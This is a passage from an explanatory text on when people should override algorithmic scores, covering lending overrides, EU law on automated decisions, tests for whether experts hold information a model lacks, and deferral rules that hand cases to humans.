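Many applicants never reach a person who could ask about facts missing from the score. *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes how software can approve or refuse an application automatically, or recommend either decision to a member of staff. Most applications for unsecured loans get an automatic answer, and if Maria's is one of them, she has nobody to show her contract to. According to the FDIC, some banks manually review all applicants whose scores fall within a certain band. That makes sense near the cut-off, where a fairly ordinary fact can change the right decision.

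### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

If the officer lends to Maria and refuses Paul, the bank will learn whether she repays, but nobody will learn whether he would have. This is the selective-labels problem again, and it makes low-side overrides much easier to check than high-side ones.

The problem also affects the score itself, because developers can see how past applicants performed only if they got a loan. Developers add about 750 refused applicants to the sample and estimate how they would have performed, which is called reject inference. If earlier officers refused people for good reasons that the inputs miss, these estimates will be too optimistic. The FDIC considers it too expensive to lend to people just to find out how they would perform.

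*Model Management Best Practices*, from FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, recommends that if staff refuse many applicants above the cut-off, the lender should approve a small portion of them and see whether they repay. Suppose staff want to refuse 300 such people, 5% of people with their scores usually default, and the lender picks 60 at random and lends to them anyway. We would expect about three defaults if the staff had noticed nothing useful, and twelve if they had found people whose real risk was 20%. A sample of 60 could probably reveal a difference that large, but the lender would need far more loans to distinguish 5% from 8%.

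### A slider for what lenders know

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to act on their own knowledge. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, and together they had nearly 500,000 customers. All the suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. Suppliers often have information that isn't available to such a model, because they visit their customers and hear about future orders.

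On 30 November 2018, about half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended limit, and they could move it up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other lenders saw only the recommendation. They could still lend a different amount, but many worked under company rules that limited how far they could depart from it. Moving the slider changed the credit report itself, so a lender could depart from the model and still have the paperwork the rules required.

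The researchers followed lending until February 2019. The lenders with sliders did not detectably change how much they lent in total, but they moved further from the recommendations, making many small cuts and fewer but larger increases. They shifted credit towards customers with lower scores, yet late payment fell by 13% more than in the other group, and debts became less likely to end up with a collection agency.

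The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, the slider made no detectable difference to payment. We would expect this if lenders were supplying facts that the model lacked, since it had the least information about private companies without accounts.

Late payment got worse among customers with many competing suppliers. Lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, rather than misjudging it. Orders did rise 68% more among lenders with the slider, but that figure covers each lender's whole business, relies partly on customers' own projections, and is surprisingly large given that total lending didn't change.

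We can't tell from the experiment which facts the lenders used. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from the amounts lent. Lenders made larger changes for customers about whom they had written comments, but not all of those comments were good evidence. One recorded a customer's promise that "we will eventually pay you guys", which is not a decisive fact. The main measure of default was a payment up to 30 days late, and the follow-up lasted only two months. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

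### How incentives distort what officers do with a fact

Suppliers who misjudge a customer lose their own company's money, but a loan officer who gets a bonus for each new loan can gain from a loan that costs the bank money. That officer has little reason to ask Paul about the factory. Costello and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and Ben-David, who found that officers rewarded for finding borrowers paid less attention to "soft" information, which doesn't fit on a form, and that their loans later did worse.

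Officers can also manipulate the inputs so that an application passes. A 2021 presentation of *Rise of the Machines*, a study of car loans, cites work by Berg and colleagues on officers' incentives to do this. If Maria's officer enters her future salary as her present one, her application may pass, and the bank will have no record of an override. Cohen and colleagues worried that federal probation officers would do the same if they could not override openly.

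Evidence on whether officers' private knowledge improves lending is mixed. Costello and colleagues cite a study by Degryse and others in which discretion helped predict defaults better than public information alone, and one by Puri and others in which loans approved on discretion performed no differently from other loans. The second result could still mean that officers chose well, if the people they approved had lower scores but repaid as well as everyone else.

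*Rise of the Machines*, the car-loan study, was a randomised experiment in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. The gap was also wider around thresholds where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

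This seems to contradict the slider experiment, in which people helped most with the customers who were hardest to assess. One explanation is that the suppliers knew their customers, whereas an underwriter of American car loans may never speak to the borrower, because the dealer often takes the application and forwards it to the lender. In a hard case, the underwriter has to weigh many recorded facts at once, which formulas generally do better. Like the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experiment also didn't test people who override the algorithm only in a few clear cases.

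In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a financial technology company whose loan officers see an AI recommendation on each small-business loan before they decide. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's advice when they used more soft information, and less when their incentives conflicted with the company's.

The officers also wrote comments that showed the researchers what kind of information they had used. *AI-assisted Lending* (2026), a discussion of the study, lists business prospects, family support, explanations of lawsuits or cash-flow problems, and referrals. These vary in quality. An officer can check that a lawsuit ended last week or that a brother has agreed to cover the payments, but "good business prospects" may be little more than a hunch. Liu describes another Chinese small-business lender whose officers collected such information by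 telephone. An applicant who knows that the loan depends on the call has an incentive to sound optimistic.

The slider experiment is stronger evidence about cause than the study by Chen and colleagues, because it assigned extra discretion at random. Chen and colleagues used a company's loan records, and the officers may have gathered more information about applicants who were already promising.

### Monitoring overrides by rate, reason and default

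The OCC handbook gives a separate formula for each kind of override:

high-side override rate = refusals at or above the cut-off ÷ all applicants at or above the cut-off

low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants pass the cut-off and staff refuse 30 of them, while 400 fail and staff approve 40. The high-side override rate is 5% and the low-side rate is 10%. The combined rate of 7% would not show that staff are twice as likely to approve an applicant who failed as to refuse one who passed.

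Lenders also ask staff to record a reason for each override, often by choosing a code from a list, so that they can compare results by reason. Suppose a bank makes 400 low-side overrides at the profit and loss figures used above. In 200 of them the officer chose "new job, contract checked", and 12 borrowers defaulted. In the other 200 the officer chose "known customer", and 30 defaulted. The first group earned the bank $40,000 and the second lost it $50,000, so the bank should keep allowing overrides for the first reason and stop allowing them for the second. A manager who saw only the combined results, a 10.5% default rate and a $10,000 loss, might want to ban low-side overrides altogether.

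The bank should compare the default rate on overrides with the break-even rate of 10%, not with the default rate among all its borrowers. Most of those borrowers scored well above the cut-off, so they should default less often than borrowers like Maria even if every override was sensible. Reason codes help only if staff choose them honestly. An analysis of the codes would be worthless if loan officers acted like the doctors in Alabama who picked the preselected reason to get rid of an allergy alert.

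When an underwriter often overrides the score, FICO advises the lender to find out why. The underwriter may misunderstand the score, may have noticed that it is getting less accurate, or may be using information the score leaves out. If many officers keep citing the same missing fact, the lender can add it to the scorecard.

US supervisors have long expected this sort of checking. The FDIC tells examiners to look for reports on how overrides perform, and a 1997 bulletin from the OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had found. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that bulletin on 17 April 2026, when the three federal bank supervisors issued new joint guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, though supervisors can still act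 against unsafe practices. It recommends that banks compare a model's results with what happened. A bank that wants to know whether its officers improve on the model would have to do the same for overrides.

### Why discretion raises the risk of discrimination

US law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Credit Card Account Management Examination Guide*, 2015). A scorecard gives applicants with the same inputs the same score, although some of those inputs may still put one group at a disadvantage. Loan officers who can override the score may treat applicants with the same inputs differently.

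This can happen without open hostility, because an outside fact reaches the officer only if the applicant mentions it or the officer asks. Suppose two nurses both score 90 and both have signed contracts for new jobs. One reminds the officer of her niece, and as they chat the officer learns about the new job and overrides the score. She politely refuses the other without learning about her contract. The override was sound, and the contract in the file supports it, but the second nurse did not get the same chance.

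Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), written for bank compliance staff, treats overrides as lending discretion that needs managing. The OCC tells examiners to check that banks have fair-lending controls on manual reviews. A bank could start by comparing how often officers approve applicants who scored below the cut-off (low-side overrides) across groups with similar scores. If officers approve 8% of these applicants in one group and 3% in another, the difference might reflect how many in each group had a good reason for an override. Asking every applicant near the cut-off the same question, such as whether their job is about to change, would help the second nurse more than reviewing the first nurse's file.

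### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives loan applicants some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the article as a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) adds that the EU's highest court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

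The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Maria could use this right to show someone her contract. Similarly, under the US Medicare guidance, an insurer may not end a patient's care on the basis of a prediction alone.

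In many loan decisions, one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied a number to banks. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). As the National Law Review explains, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

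Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, gives two of the CJEU's reasons. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If the score didn't count as a decision, applicants would also lose some of their rights under Article 22, including the right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

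The judgment makes the low-side override rate legally relevant. If a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with insufficient scores, it can hardly deny that it draws strongly on the score, even if an employee signs each refusal. A bank that refuses 850 can deny this more plausibly, even if it chose the 150 exceptions on hunches.

If the score counts as the decision, the duty to provide human intervention may fall on the credit agency, whose staff have never met the applicant and don't know the terms of the loan. The bank's loan officer is in a much better position to judge evidence such as a job contract.

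### The right to an explanation

To point out a missing fact, a person first needs to know what the score took into account. In the second judgment, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a mobile phone company had turned down an Austrian customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved.

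The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the court as requiring an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

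Such an explanation would tell Maria that the score had counted her short time in her current job and had no input for her next one, so she would know which document to send. The explanation would be less useful to a bank that wants to catch cases like Paul's, since he has no reason to complain about a score that is too favourable.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement, but it specifies little about what the person involved must be able to do. The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI used to assess people's creditworthiness. Besides its clause on automation bias, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limitations and decide in any case to disregard, override or reverse the output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to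 choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Unlike NaviHealth's case managers, a loan officer could approve Maria without risking dismissal if the lender followed the spirit of these rules. But Article 14 does not require anyone to ask Maria about her plans.

These obligations will not apply to lenders until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay for high-risk uses, including assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 22 and the two judgments already apply. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process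 in July 2026, when Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement over its content had delayed a vote by member states.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policies and argues that they assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, while the evidence suggests they mostly can't. He says the promise of oversight then makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person at the end of the process when something goes wrong. An article he co-wrote, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), applies the warning to companies as well and says that calling human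 involvement "meaningful" does not solve the problem.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports him. Most of the bail judges did worse than the score, and even experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often than not. Working conditions make this worse because reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, as Green says in Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

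The best reply is that he is mainly describing a different job. People usually do badly when they have to spot a model's errors using the same inputs as the model, but they may do well when they have to supply a fact it lacks, as the suppliers with sliders did for customers about whom there was little public information. If a lender removed the person who supplies such facts because people are poor at auditing models, Maria would be refused for a reason that one call to the hospital could have resolved.

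How the lender sets up the job also seems to matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This suggests that people can oversee an algorithm to some extent, but a rule that merely requires a person to be present wouldn't bring about this change in how officers work.

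The reply therefore does not justify every oversight rule. Green proposes that agencies be required to show that oversight works before they use it to justify a tool. Lenders could do this more easily than most government agencies, because they can compare the default rates of their low-side overrides with the break-even rate and lend to a random sample of the people their officers want to refuse. Article 14 requires that an officer be able to reject a score, but it does not require the lender to check whether officers who do so are usually right.

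## Emergency rooms and college advising: testing whether experts use facts the model lacks

A lender can learn whether its officers' overrides were profitable by waiting for the loans to come due. But before an organisation lets experts override a score at all, it needs to know whether they have information about the outcome that no model could extract from the recorded inputs.

Experts can know facts that a model lacks and still predict less accurately than it does, so comparing accuracy doesn't show whether they have such knowledge. An organisation that went by accuracy alone would trust the 10% of bail judges who did better than the score and ignore the rest, some of whom may have known important facts and used them badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that separates what experts know from how accurate they are.

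### How a worse forecaster can know more

Their illustration is an invented outcome with three parts:

outcome = recorded fact + unrecorded fact + luck

The recorded fact can be any number from −2 to 2, the unrecorded fact can be any number from −1 to 1, and luck has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The model's only input is the recorded fact, and it predicts exactly that number, which is the best prediction possible from that input. The expert knows both facts but counts each only as +1 if positive or −1 if negative, then adds the two. She is also inconsistent from one case to the next.

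The model's average squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Luck accounts for 1 point of each. Lacking the unrecorded fact adds 0.33 to the model's error. The expert's crude counting adds 0.33 to hers for each of the two facts, and her inconsistency adds 1. An expert with the same habits who didn't know the unrecorded fact would also have an error of 2.67, so we can't distinguish the two experts by their accuracy.

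The better-informed expert's forecasts are still useful. If we subtract the +1 or −1 for the recorded fact from her forecast and add a quarter of the remainder to the model's prediction, the error falls to about 1.21, which is lower than either the model's error or hers.

### The swap test, step by step

The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may lead us to reject. Here it is that once we know the inputs, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols:

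H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Y is the outcome, Ŷ the expert's prediction and X the inputs. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The test has five steps:

1. Pair up cases with the same inputs, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes in all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.
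5. Work out how often the swapped predictions did at least as well as the real ones. If this was rare, reject the null hypothesis.

An expert who uses only the inputs has no reason to treat the two cases in a pair differently, so swapping her predictions for them should not change accuracy on average. If swapping usually makes the predictions worse, she must be telling apart cases with identical inputs. No formula that uses only those inputs can do this, because it has to give both cases the same answer.

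Suppose a doctor sees ten pairs of patients with matching charts. In each pair, only one patient turns out to need hospital care, and the doctor admits only one. She chooses the right patient in nine pairs. If she were guessing, there would be 1,024 equally likely sets of choices. One has all ten right and ten have exactly nine right, so guessing would do at least as well in 11 of 1,024 cases, or about 1%.

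Swapping the doctor's decisions doesn't change the number of mistakes in pairs where both patients had the same outcome or received the same decision, so those pairs don't affect the result. In the other pairs, choosing wrongly means one unnecessary admission and one missed patient, so the result doesn't depend on which mistake we think is worse.

### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23, to help decide whom to admit. Its nine inputs are two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools, or has fainted with this illness. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can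 safely go home. The score leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor can ask about them, but the hospital's records may not list them if the patient has rarely had medical care.

The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

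| Who decides | Patients admitted | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Rule: admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Rule: admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Rule: admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

Doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients, compared with 60% for the rule that admits people who score above 1. The strictest rule was right for 79%, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care.

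The doctors clearly passed the test, although the score looks at least as good as they are. Of 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, 44 counted, and the doctors were right in 42 of them. Someone guessing would do that well about once in 18 billion attempts.

The score sorts blood-test results into broad bands, while doctors see the exact figures, so Alur and colleagues repeated the test with exact readings. In the 1,000 closest pairs, doctors were right in 36 of the 42 that counted, so the broad bands are probably not the main explanation. But the doctors' extra facts may still have been in the hospital's computer, for instance in a list of medicines, in which case the hospital could add them to the model.

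A more serious doubt is that outcomes may be missing for patients who were sent home. A patient at home can't have urgent treatment on the ward, and the researchers could not see returns to hospitals outside the system. If the bleeding stops by itself or the patient goes to one of those hospitals, the doctor's decision looks right even if it was a guess. Some bleeding does stop without treatment, so missing outcomes may well explain part of the result. To explain all of it, more than nine in ten of the patients who would have had a bad outcome recorded after admission would have to have none recorded after going home.

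### Finding the patients for whom a doctor's view helps

The swap test can't identify which patients doctors know more about. In a sequel, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) first looked separately at each set of patients with identical inputs. But the 2,893 patients formed 669 sets, most with only a handful of people, and about 33 sets would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

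They therefore formed larger groups of patients whose inputs differ, but not in a way that helps a model predict the outcome. The researcher first picks a class of models, such as all those that ask at most three yes-or-no questions about a patient. A group is "indistinguishable" for that class if:

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group, for every model f in the class

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number. The formula means that within the group, no model in the class makes predictions that track the outcomes much. If the doctor's decisions do track the outcomes, she is adding predictive information that those models can't.

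Suppose such a group has 100 patients, of whom 50 need hospital care. The best a model can do is give everyone a 50% chance, which has an average squared error of 0.25. The doctor admits 50 patients, and 40 of them need care. If we predict 80% for the patients she admits and 20% for those she sends home, the error falls to 0.16. The covariance between her decisions and the outcomes is 0.15, and the improvement of 0.09 is four times its square. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement over any model in the class is at least four times the squared covariance, minus 2α.

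The method sorted the emergency patients into seven groups. Doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these groups, but the overall gain was small. Among 724 patients the researchers set aside for checking, adding the doctor's decision cut the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be chance.

The groups may be more useful for deciding when to ask a doctor. For each group, a hospital could admit everybody, send everybody home or leave the decision to the doctor. One such policy leaves a single group, 14% of patients, to doctors and automates the rest. For every 1,000 patients, it would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but miss about ten more people who needed care. Under guidelines, a rule should catch at least 99% of such people, but this one catches 97.4%. The researchers also chose it after comparing 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients,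 so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the same method to three radiologists and eight leading algorithms checking 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms did about equally well. But on the 148 images where all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, the radiologists' answers correlated more strongly with the truth.

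The radiologists did little or no better than the algorithms on those 148 patients. The published percentages imply that 106 of the patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right 106 times, while the three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. The radiologists' opinions were still informative. Of the 35 patients the first radiologist cleared, 18 did not have the condition, compared with 42 of all 148. But the radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no outside facts about the patients. They read the same input differently, and a better algorithm might learn to read it that way too.

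### College advisers

Expertise is harder to test in advising because an adviser tries to change how a student will do as well as predict it. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a trial of intensive advising at Georgia State University, where advisers had software that predicted which students were at risk. The trial randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 to intensive or ordinary advising. Intensive advising raised grades and graduation rates, but this doesn't show whether the software or the advisers' knowledge made the difference.

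Five advisers logged what they did at each meeting, choosing from a list of 20 actions. Schechtman and colleagues paired students who were similar when they enrolled and swapped the advisers' actions between them, instead of swapping predictions. They checked whether an action was associated with a grade average of at least 3.5 that term, or with returning the next term. They looked for links with bad outcomes as well as good ones, because a good adviser may spend the most time on students in trouble.

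Five actions were significantly linked to outcomes after correction for the number of tests. Students whose advisers worked on a degree plan with them tended to get high grades. Students whose advisers told them to make an appointment, corrected their timetable or warned them about their progress tended not to get them. Students whose advisers recommended a timetable were more likely to return.

These five actions made up 5,615 of the 8,385 in the log, hence the estimate that two in three were "plausibly 'expertly targeted'". I would not take that as the share of decisions that used an outside fact, because it counts every use of an action once the action as a whole passes the test, and advisers routinely recommended timetables to most students. The pairs also matched only on facts from enrolment, so an adviser who warned a student because of last term's grades would seem to have special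 knowledge, even though a model could use those grades too.

A deeper problem is that, without further assumptions, data on inputs, actions and outcomes can't show whether an action worked because the expert knew something extra, as Schechtman and colleagues prove. Suppose an adviser recommends a timetable to 50 of 100 students with the same records, and 40 of those 50 return, compared with 30 of the other 50. She may have found students whose jobs clashed with their classes and worked out a timetable that let them stay. Or any timetable may help, and she handed them out at random. Or timetables may do nothing, and she gave them to students who asked about next term because they already planned to return.

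They therefore read 1,594 of the advisers' comments. Some describe facts that a student database is unlikely to hold. One student had a health condition that made walking difficult and needed classrooms close together. Another was at college only because their father had pressured them and had promised to give it a year, so the adviser looked for classes that might inspire the student. But of the 166 reasons the researchers counted for telling a student to make an appointment, 109 were low engagement, such as missing an earlier appointment, which software could easily record.

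### When is it worth asking about unusual circumstances?

These studies test whether experts have outside facts. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) instead uses a mathematical model to examine how much we should expect to gain from someone who can look for them. An algorithm uses the same long list of inputs for everyone, while a person has time for fewer facts but can choose different ones for each case.

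Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient might matter. The algorithm uses 18 of them, while a doctor can learn only two, but they are the best two for this patient. The value of context is how much better off the patient is when the doctor learns those facts than when she learns none of the 20:

value of context = best result with a few chosen facts − result with none of them

Iakovlev and Liang assume that the patient has no idea in advance which facts matter or in which direction, and under that assumption the average value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. In the example, the patient can choose among 211 ways to tell the doctor two facts or fewer. But the other 18 facts can still combine in 262,144 ways, and the doctor's estimate is an average over all of them. Averages over so many possibilities barely differ, so even the best of the 211 choices hardly changes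 her estimate. Adding facts gives the patient more choices, but it also makes the averages more alike, and the second effect is stronger.

A patient who wants an accurate assessment should then choose the algorithm. If the algorithm uses 90% of the facts and the doctor uses 10%, 14 facts are enough for this to hold, under fairly mild conditions on the patient's preferences. A patient who fears a very bad assessment more than they value a very good one should choose the doctor, because an assessor who knows less gives less extreme assessments.

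The result depends heavily on the assumption that patients don't know the significance of their facts, which excludes broken legs, whose effect everyone knows. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 disaster and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Mentioning it can be very valuable, however many other facts there are. The result can also fail if only a few facts matter and the doctor has time to hear them all. It is therefore a good argument against overrides based on a long conversation full of unusual details whose significance nobody knows, but a poor one against overrides based on a fact with a well-known effect.

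### Near matches, missing outcomes and rare facts

An organisation needs many pairs of cases with identical inputs to run the swap test. If the matches are only approximate, the patient with the slightly worse chart is more likely to be ill and to get a bed, so the doctor gets credit for knowledge that was in the chart. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three inputs and an expert who knew nothing else. When they used all 250 possible pairs, the test wrongly indicated every time that the expert had extra knowledge. Their main hospital result avoids this problem because the inputs were identical within each of the 1,000 pairs, but the college study had no exact matches.

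Using only the closest pairs reduces this error but makes real knowledge harder to detect. In other simulations, 150 pairs were usually enough to detect an expert who chose correctly 60% of the time. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time to be detected.

The test also needs an outcome for both members of a pair. In bail, the selective-labels problem rules out pairs in which a judge released one defendant and detained the other, which are exactly the pairs that would show whether she had information the model lacked.

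Rare facts are the hardest to detect. Suppose one patient in 500 has a decisive fact that only the doctor knows. A sample of 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 patients, would include about four such patients. If the doctor gets all four of their pairs right and guesses on 40 other pairs that count, getting half of those right, her total is 24 out of 44. Someone guessing on all 44 would do at least that well about one time in three.

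As with the bail judges, an unimpressive overall result can hide the cases in which this doctor had such a fact, even though she was right in all of them. To find those cases, a hospital would have to record claimed exceptions, as Meehl suggested, until it had enough to evaluate.

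## Predictive models that withhold a score or hand a case to a person

Some predictive models can withhold a score or pass a case to a person. Allegheny County's tool, for example, showed no score when it had too little data about a family. But these models do this based only on their inputs, so a fact outside those inputs cannot trigger it.

Suppose a hospital forecasts which patients will go home by Friday, so it can promise their beds to others. Ana and Beth are both 74, both live with a sister, and both had a hip replaced on Monday. All their other inputs match too. Of 1,000 past patients with those inputs, 960 went home by Friday, so the model gives each woman a 96% chance. But Beth has just told a nurse that she lives on the sixth floor and that her building's lift will be out of order for two weeks. She can't climb six flights of stairs on a new hip.

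The 96% figure is correct for the group, but any model using the same inputs would give both women the same forecast with the same confidence, because it could not tell them apart.

### What the usual warnings catch

With a confidence threshold, the hospital uses a forecast only if the model's confidence is above a set level, such as 95%. This rules out forecasts for patients whose inputs fit both outcomes. For example, the hospital wouldn't use the forecast for a patient with a slight fever if only half of similar patients went home on time.

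An uncertainty threshold can work well for choosing which cases to hand to a person. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* describes software that classified 92.4% of cases correctly. When the researchers set aside the 20% with the highest uncertainty for a dermatologist, accuracy on the rest rose to 98.2%. Out of 1,000 cases, about 62 of the 76 mistakes would be among the 200 set aside. But if two moles look identical in their photographs, the software will assign both the same uncertainty, even if one patient says that hers has doubled in size since spring.

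A prediction interval gives a range instead of a single number. Suppose the model's 90% interval for Ana and Beth is a stay of three to six days. It should be right for about 900 of every 1,000 such patients. If ten of the 1,000 can't get into their homes, the interval can be wrong about all ten and still meet its target, which allows for 100 misses. A wide interval does show that a patient's stay is hard to predict from the inputs. If the interval were three to 25 days, the hospital would know not to promise that bed to anyone.

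A detector of unusual inputs compares a patient with the cases used to build the model. It might flag a patient aged 103, or one whose weight was entered as 700 kilograms because somebody left out a decimal point. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* argues that a medical model's confidence should fall predictably in such cases. Beth's inputs are ordinary, so the detector would not flag her.

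### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, sets the confidence threshold by comparing the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review:

withhold the forecast if (1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a wrong forecast costs the hospital $600 and a nurse's review costs $30. The hospital should send a forecast for review if its chance of being wrong is above 5% (30 divided by 600), which means the model's confidence is below 95%. At 90% confidence, the expected cost of an error is $60, twice the cost of a review. At 96%, the model's confidence for both Ana and Beth, the expected cost is $24, so the hospital should use the forecast.

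This is the right policy for the group, because reviewing all 1,000 patients would cost $30,000 and save at most $24,000. For Beth, the expected cost of an error is close to $600, but the hospital could treat her differently only if it already knew about the lift.

Chow's rule also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give a more general cost formula that includes the reviewer's errors. It leads to this rule:

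hand over the case if the model's chance of error > the person's chance of error + (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If nurses are wrong about 3% of such patients, a review is worthwhile only when the model's chance of error exceeds 8%, so the confidence threshold falls from 95% to 92%.

### Learning when people do better

A nurse's chance of error varies with the kind of patient. In learned deferral, the software estimates that chance from past cases for which the developers have the inputs, the outcome and the person's prediction. It then searches for kinds of case in which people made fewer mistakes than the model. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a version in which consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee.

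Learned deferral can use facts outside the model's inputs without recording them. Suppose the model is wrong about 12% of patients who live alone, while nurses are wrong about only 4%, because they ask these patients how they will manage at home. The gap of eight percentage points exceeds the five needed to justify a review, so the system hands these patients to nurses.

The system would not hand Beth's case to a nurse. Suppose that in her group the nurses correctly identify all ten patients who can't get into their homes, but otherwise do no better than the model. They are wrong about 30 patients in 1,000, compared with 40 for the model. A $30 review would therefore save an average of only $6, so the system leaves the whole group to the model, even though the nurses were right about every patient with Beth's problem. If no past patient had had a broken lift, the data would not reflect the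 problem at all.

Developers can also train a model on experts' past decisions when outcomes are missing. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, train a model on experts' decisions where the experts seem to agree and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. They also propose a version that defers to people. In child-protection data, they found cases that hotline workers treated as high-risk but a model trained to predict removal from home did not. The method helps with selective labels, because when experts always make the same decision about some kind of case, there may be no outcomes to learn from. But experts can agree because they share a bias, and the data alone can't rule this out.

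### Deferral in breast and tuberculosis screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple form of learned deferral called CoDoC. Its only input is the confidence score that a separate diagnostic AI gives to an image. CoDoC learns from past cases the scores at which clinicians were more likely than the AI to be right, and it refers images with those scores to a clinician.

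The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Normally two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement.

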